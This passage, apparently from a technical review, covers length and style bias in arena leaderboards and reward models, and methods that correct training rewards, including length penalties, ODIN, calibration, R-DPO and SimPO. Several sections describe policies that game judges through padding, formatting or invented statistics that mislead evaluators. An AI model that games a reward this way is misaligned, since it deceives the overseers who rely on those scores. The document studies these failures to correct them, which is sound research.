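Arena's policy of April 2026 still allows companies to test several versions of an unreleased model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* states that a score from such testing remains "preliminary" until the released model has enough new votes. A company that wants a model listed on the leaderboard shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical.

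### What a coefficient can't show

All these regressions use votes on answers whose lengths were not assigned at random, so a coefficient for length can include the value of other qualities that vary with length.

To see why, suppose that the log-odds of winning depend on the difference in useful content, $\Delta u$, and the difference in length, $\Delta \ell$:

$$\beta_A-\beta_B+a\,\Delta u+b\,\Delta \ell$$

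Suppose also that longer answers tend to be more useful, so that $\Delta u=c\,\Delta \ell$ plus unrelated variation. A regression that includes length but not usefulness will estimate a length coefficient of roughly $b+ac$. Arena's 0.249 could be about 0.20 from length itself and 0.05 from useful content, or the reverse. The two can't be separated using the votes alone, and controlling for length removes both from the score.

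The deduction for length can be substantial. On the usual rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a coefficient of 0.249 deducts about 43 points per standard deviation of length. A model that writes long answers loses those points whether its extra words are padding or a full explanation. LMSYS gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better, and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Even a trial would have to specify what the added words contain, because repetition and useful detail affect readers differently.

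In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested whether adjusting rankings for style makes them better measures of capability. They analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a government-run arena where people vote on answers in French. Adjusting for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 models by at least ten places. gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places. But comparisons with external benchmarks gave no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. They recommend publishing both rankings so that readers can see how much each model's position depends on the adjustment.

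A style-controlled rank shouldn't be read as a measure of pure content, but this doesn't mean that the style adjustment failed. Benchmarks of knowledge or reasoning don't measure everything that makes an answer good, and clear presentation is part of what people want from an assistant.

The effects of features that occur together are also hard to separate. In the French data, an increase of one standard deviation in headers was associated with 22% higher odds of winning when headers were the only feature in the regression, but 9% higher odds when the regression also included bold, lists, emojis and code blocks. Bold had a smaller effect in conversations with several turns, perhaps because those users paid more attention to the content. But users choose whether to continue, so these conversations may differ from shorter ones in other ways.

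The coefficients also vary between groups of voters and models. Huang, Wang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, then collected human votes on the results. They repeated the process after giving the agents the votes on their own models. Their regression used Arena's four features but estimated the coefficients afresh:

| | Arena, 2024 | Arena, 2025 | *RSI Arena*, first round | *RSI Arena*, second round |
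|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The 2025 figures come from the regression that also included emojis and tone. In *RSI Arena*, lists mattered about as much as length, and the effect of bold disappeared between rounds. Much of this variation is probably noise, since the two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes. In the first round, the 95% interval for length was −0.04 to 0.37. Small arenas can't estimate these effects precisely, but using Arena's coefficients instead would mean assuming that their voters and models resemble Arena's.

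### Training towards a controlled score

A regression corrects only for the features it includes. The strongest stable association in the French study was with varied vocabulary, which Arena's four features don't cover. An increase of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety was associated with 17% higher odds of winning, compared with 11% for bold text. Other qualities are even harder to count, such as the invented statistics and consistent arguments that policies used to mislead evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Controlling for the number of words or asterisks would not correct for these.

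A model trained towards a controlled score can gain from any feature the score doesn't control for, as Zhang and colleagues' policies may have done with formatting on AlpacaEval. A good controlled score therefore doesn't prove that the training reward is free of bias.

A model can gain votes even from the listed features, because the regression deducts only their average effect. Suppose a bulleted list helps with recipes, hurts in letters of condolence and helps slightly on average. A model that uses lists only for recipes will gain more votes than the regression deducts. That advantage seems fair, because choosing the right format for the request is part of writing well. A model could gain a similar advantage less fairly by learning which prompts attract voters who like padding.

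*RSI Arena* gives a realistic example of a gain in style-controlled score that is hard to interpret. After receiving the votes on its model, an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash retrained the model, and the median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The model's style-controlled score went from 207 points below that of NVIDIA's own assistant, which was trained from the same base, to 35 points below. The longer answers may well have been better, since 61 tokens is too short for many questions. But across the ten models, changes in human ratings had no clear relation to changes in benchmark scores ($\rho=-0.19$). The gain could reflect useful content that the old answers lacked, a benefit of length that the style control didn't remove, or both.

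## How can the training reward be corrected?

Developers can subtract a length penalty from the judge's score, change the reward model so that its scores depend less on length, or change how training uses preference pairs. When well tuned, each of these corrections has reduced length with little measured loss of quality. The size of the correction is hard to set, because too small a correction leaves padding in place and too large a one makes the policy leave out useful text. Several recent reward models already penalise wordy answers too much.

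### Charging for length

The simplest correction is a *length penalty* that grows with every token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ is the penalty per 100 tokens. Researchers still use this form, for example in the 2026 experiments in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

Suppose a judge gives 1.2 to a 400-token answer and 1.0 to a 200-token answer. A length penalty of 0.1 per 100 tokens takes 0.4 from the long answer and 0.2 from the short one, so both end up at 0.8. The penalty treats useful text and padding alike, so any larger penalty would give the short answer the higher reward, even if the other 200 tokens contained a warning that the reader needed.

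The earlier calculation of how answers grow gives a rough idea of the right charge. It assumed that the judge adds $a$ to the reward for each token, which moves the average length by $a\sigma^2/\beta$. With a penalty, the shift becomes

$$\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{100}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}$$

In that example, a reward of 0.2 per 100 tokens lengthened the average answer from 200 to 272 tokens. A penalty of 0.1 per 100 tokens would halve the growth, and a penalty of 0.2 would cancel it. A penalty of 0.3 would cut the average to 164 tokens, shorter than before training. The right penalty therefore depends on how strongly the judge favors length, which developers rarely know in advance.

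*ODIN* (2024), a study of length in PPO and a related algorithm, notes that removing the link between reward and length requires knowing how the two vary together, and that this relationship shifts during training as the policy's answers change. The study therefore tuned the length penalty by trial and error.

A fixed length penalty also doesn't transfer well between reward models, because they score on different scales. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, subtracted 0.001 per character from the scores of 33 reward models. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. For some models that strongly favoured long answers, the penalty never changed which answer the model preferred.

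Developers have tried several other forms:

- *Scaling.* The reward shrinks by a growing proportion as the answer gets longer, as in Li, Lou and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-8B.
- *A bonus for brevity among good answers.* NVIDIA used this for Nemotron 3 Nano. A short but poor answer earns no bonus.
- *A target range.* The policy earns a reward for staying within set lengths, as Meta's moderation models did.
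- *Reward clipping.* Any score above a limit $c$ counts as $c$, so the policy gains nothing by pushing its score higher. In *ODIN*'s experiments, a well-chosen limit helped, but a limit of 1 could stop the policy from learning from better answers.

### Length rules for hidden reasoning

Many recent models write hidden reasoning before the answer. A rule for the length of this reasoning has a different purpose from a rule for the length of the answer, because the user doesn't have to read the reasoning but the model may need it to answer correctly.

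Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, tested three such rules at the company Gnani.AI. They trained an unreleased 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages against an LLM judge that compared pairs of answers. The length of the model's reasoning, which the judge never saw, drifted during training, so the researchers added a rule to the reward.

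| Rule for hidden reasoning | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Reward the shortest reasoning | Average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero |
| Reward reasoning close to a target length | Reasoning became 60% shorter and AIME scores fell by more than 25 points |
| Charge only for reasoning above a generous budget | The judge's scores held up, and the researchers adopted this rule |

AIME is a mathematics competition with checkable answers. Under the first rule, the judge's score improved even as the reasoning disappeared, so the loss could not be detected from that score.

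The adopted rule works differently because it is flat over most of its range. In its simplest form, for reasoning of length $h$ and a budget $B$, the charge is

$$\lambda \max(0,\, h - B)$$

Reasoning below the budget gets the same penalty whatever its length, so the policy gains nothing by shortening it further. A bonus for the shortest reasoning, however, always rewards further cuts. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, even a tiny bonus can determine the update when the judge's scores are nearly equal. In an earlier training run, Raj and colleagues guarded against this by never dividing by less than 0.05.

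Separately, the visible answers grew longer. On tests that ask for a short phrase from a passage, the judge-trained model put the phrase in a full sentence, adding a median of 9 to 17 tokens. It included the right phrase about as often as before, but its F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the expected answer, fell by 24 to 38 points.

Suppose the expected answer is two words long and the model writes a 14-word sentence containing both. The expected words make up only one-seventh of the sentence, so its F1 score is 0.25 instead of 1. Many readers would be happy with the sentence, but it would not work for a program that needs only the phrase. Limiting hidden reasoning does not help with this problem.

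Raj and colleagues first tried to offset the judge's influence by using a checkable reward for 30% of prompts. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, so the training system discarded 35–49% of the checkable groups. Because it discarded none of the judged groups, the intended 70:30 mixture of judged and checkable groups became roughly 80:20, and the researchers stopped the run.

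A different repair worked better. The researchers trained the later model to match the next-token probabilities of the model from before judge training. This recovered 81% of the losses across six tests. The model kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and about three-quarters of its gains in code and mathematics. The repair also had drawbacks, including a loss of 2.6 points on a test of instruction-following.

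### Separate scores for length and quality

Changing the reward model can remove the need to choose a length penalty. *ODIN* trains a reward model with two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Their sum is trained to predict human preferences, as the single score is in an ordinary reward model. After training, *ODIN* discards $r^L$ and uses only $r^Q$ as the reward.

In simplified form, the training loss is

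$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta r^Q + \Delta r^L\big) + \big|\rho(r^Q, n)\big| - \rho(r^L, n) + \big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

- The first term is the usual loss for preference pairs. Each $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.
- The next two terms push the correlation $\rho$ between the quality score and length towards zero, and push the correlation between the length score and length towards 1.
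- The last term keeps the two outputs' weights, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, at right angles, so that they draw on different information inside the model.

Setting the quality output's weights to zero would satisfy every term except the first, so the researchers also fixed the size of the weights.

The reward model was trained on about 22,000 human comparisons. A rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while agreement with human choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The reward model was then used to train Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and policies were compared at similar average answer lengths. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained on the quality score generally beat those trained on an ordinary reward model, including those that used clipping or a length penalty. Eight students also preferred answers from the quality-score policies at all three lengths tested, although the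 students' instructions listed brevity as a virtue.

The new reward model still tended to choose longer answers, however:

| | Ordinary reward model | *ODIN* |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. That share and the accuracies in the table imply that the ordinary reward model chose the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and *ODIN*'s in about 73%. This drop is modest, even though the correlation between reward and length had almost vanished in *ODIN*'s model.

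One possible explanation is that the correlation mixes answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, which score 1.0 and 1.2, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens, which score 0.9 and 1.1. Across the four answers, the correlation between score and length is zero, yet the longer answer scores higher on both prompts. GRPO, DPO and best-of-n all compare answers to the same prompt, so a policy could still learn to write longer answers.

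### Adjusting scores after training

Huang and colleagues correct an existing reward model's scores without retraining it. They assume that each score is the sum of the answer's true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias as the average score of answers of about that length, then subtract it:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat r(n)$$

To get $\hat r(n)$, the method fits a separate regression around each length, giving more weight to answers of similar length and less to outliers. The resulting curve can rise steeply among short answers and level off among long ones, which a fixed length penalty can't capture. The curve also adapts to each reward model's scale.

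The long answer at the start of this section scored 1.2 and the short one scored 1.0. If answers of around 400 tokens score 1.3 on average and answers of around 200 tokens score 0.8, the long answer is slightly worse than usual for its length, and its corrected reward is −0.1. The short answer is better than usual for its length, and its corrected reward is +0.2.

The average correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02 across the 33 reward models. When Huang and colleagues combined the method with a length penalty, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by an average of 3.11 points, though a few models became slightly less accurate. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. Applying the method to headings, lists and bold type instead of length raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

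The corrected scores can also be used to choose preference pairs for DPO. In one experiment with Llama 3 8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with a length penalty and 50.5% with the new method. The simple penalty achieved most of the gain. Both corrections also reduced how much DPO lowered the models' average scores on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning.

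The method assumes that long answers are, on average, no better than short ones. If they are better, subtracting the average removes credit they deserve, as length control can on a leaderboard.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

The correction that *One Bias After Another* applied to hedged answers also works for length. It acts on the reward model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes before producing a score. The researchers collect examples that differ mainly in one feature, such as short and wordy versions of the same correct solution. They average the activations for each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents the feature. They then remove that direction from the activations $h$ of any new answer before the model scores it:

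$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The procedure needs only a small set of examples.

The researchers tested it on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each problem had a wrong solution, a correct solution of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordy correct solution (about 480 words). A reward model that judges correctness should score each correct solution above the wrong one equally often.

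| Reward model | Concise, before | Wordy, before | Concise, after | Wordy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The figures show how often each model preferred the correct solution, before and after the correction. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, rewarded wordiness and couldn't recognise correct solutions of ordinary length. The four newer models made the opposite mistake, often choosing a wrong answer over a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

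These newer models still give longer answers higher scores in general, as the correlations on RewardBench 2 showed. This is compatible with their results on wordy solutions, because longer answers on a general test may contain more information, while the wordy solutions here mostly add explanation to an answer that is already complete. A further length penalty would worsen these models' mistakes on wordy solutions. Removing the direction reduced the gap for all four models, in some cases by raising the rewards of long answers.

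Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In some models, the procedure also reduced a bias towards options in particular positions.

The study also compared this correction with Huang and colleagues' method in best-of-n sampling, using 64 answers to each prompt from a small Llama model. On AlpacaEval prompts, Huang and colleagues' method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all the prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, though, the correlation was 0.10 without a correction, 0.12 with their method and 0.04 with the direction removed. On GSM8K, the chosen answers were correct 62.1% of the time without a correction, 61.2% with Huang and colleagues' method and 62.8% with the direction removed. These differences are small, and the study didn't train a policy with either correction. The correlations do show, however,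 that checking pooled answers isn't enough to establish that a reward is suitable for training.

The approach worked poorly on two biases, one of which was agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it in 24–63% of cases, even on questions they judged correctly without the suggestion. Removing a direction for agreement often discouraged helpful agreement as well. On mathematics questions that the AllenAI model had originally judged wrongly, the correction reduced how often it followed a user's correct suggestion from 96% to 28%. On questions it had judged correctly, it followed wrong suggestions 89% of the time, up from 76%.

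The other was a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The correlation between an answer's reward and how typical the answer was of a given model averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.37 for one model. The researchers argue that this style is too entangled with content for a single direction to capture it.

### Changing preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so its length corrections go into the training objective. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO needs these corrections because it can exaggerate a small length difference in its training data. In a dataset of conversations, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens, 5% more than the 75.7 for rejected answers, but DPO produced answers about twice as long as either.

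They traced this to the reward implied by the trained policy, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset. But length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on the policy's own answers, which were often longer than any in the dataset.

Their correction, known as R-DPO, starts by adding a charge of $\alpha$ per token to the objective that DPO is derived from. The best policy is then

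$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha n}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha n + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant. If $m$ is the margin between the chosen and rejected answers in ordinary DPO, the new loss is

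$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(n_c - n_r)\big)$$

where $n_c$ and $n_r$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. The added term lets length account for part of the labeller's choice, so the policy has less to learn from a pair in which the longer answer won.

Each pair's training weight is proportional to $\sigma(-m-\alpha(n_c-n_r))$. At the start of training $m$ is zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a value Park and colleagues used for conversation, the weight falls to 0.27 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

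Park and colleagues tested R-DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Answers became much shorter with no significant change in win rate, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. Strengthening the KL penalty in ordinary DPO can also shorten answers, but at the same length, R-DPO's win rates were nearly 20% higher for conversation and 15% higher for summaries. R-DPO's added penalty targets only length, so the policy can still change in other ways that a stronger KL penalty would restrict.

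Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the reward itself. Their method drops the reference policy and uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{n}\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

Dividing by $n$ matters because a total log-probability falls with every added token. If each token has a probability of 0.8, the total is −22 for 100 tokens and −45 for 200, but the average is −0.22 for both. Without the division, a chosen answer that is longer than the rejected one starts with a much lower score, and training has to inflate the probability of long text to reverse the order. *SimPO* also requires the chosen answer to outscore the rejected one by a set margin.

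| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | *SimPO* | *SimPO* without division by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% | – |

*SimPO* divides its reward by answer length, and without that division the policy wrote long, repetitive text. On AlpacaEval win rates corrected for length, R-DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO in three of four settings, and *SimPO* did better than both in all four. Shorter answers don't explain this advantage. Starting from the Llama chat model, answers averaged 1,825 characters with *SimPO* and 1,837 with DPO, both slightly below the original model's 1,899. So DPO doesn't always lengthen answers, and a method that removes a length bias may help mainly by making better use of the preference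 data. Meng and colleagues caution that *SimPO* could in principle allow reward hacking because it has no reference policy, although they saw no collapse in well-tuned runs.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) introduces SamPO, which keeps the reference policy. DPO's implied reward adds up one term per token, so a longer answer contributes more terms. If every term is 0.01, a 300-token answer gets a reward of 3 and a 100-token answer gets 1. SamPO randomly samples the same number of tokens from each answer, in this case 100, so both get a reward of 1. A related method in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) made answers 10–40% shorter while improving performance.

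*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examines *SimPO*'s objective. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, extend the idea behind R-DPO to any feature that developers can name. They use the labellers' votes to estimate how strongly the labellers favoured that feature.
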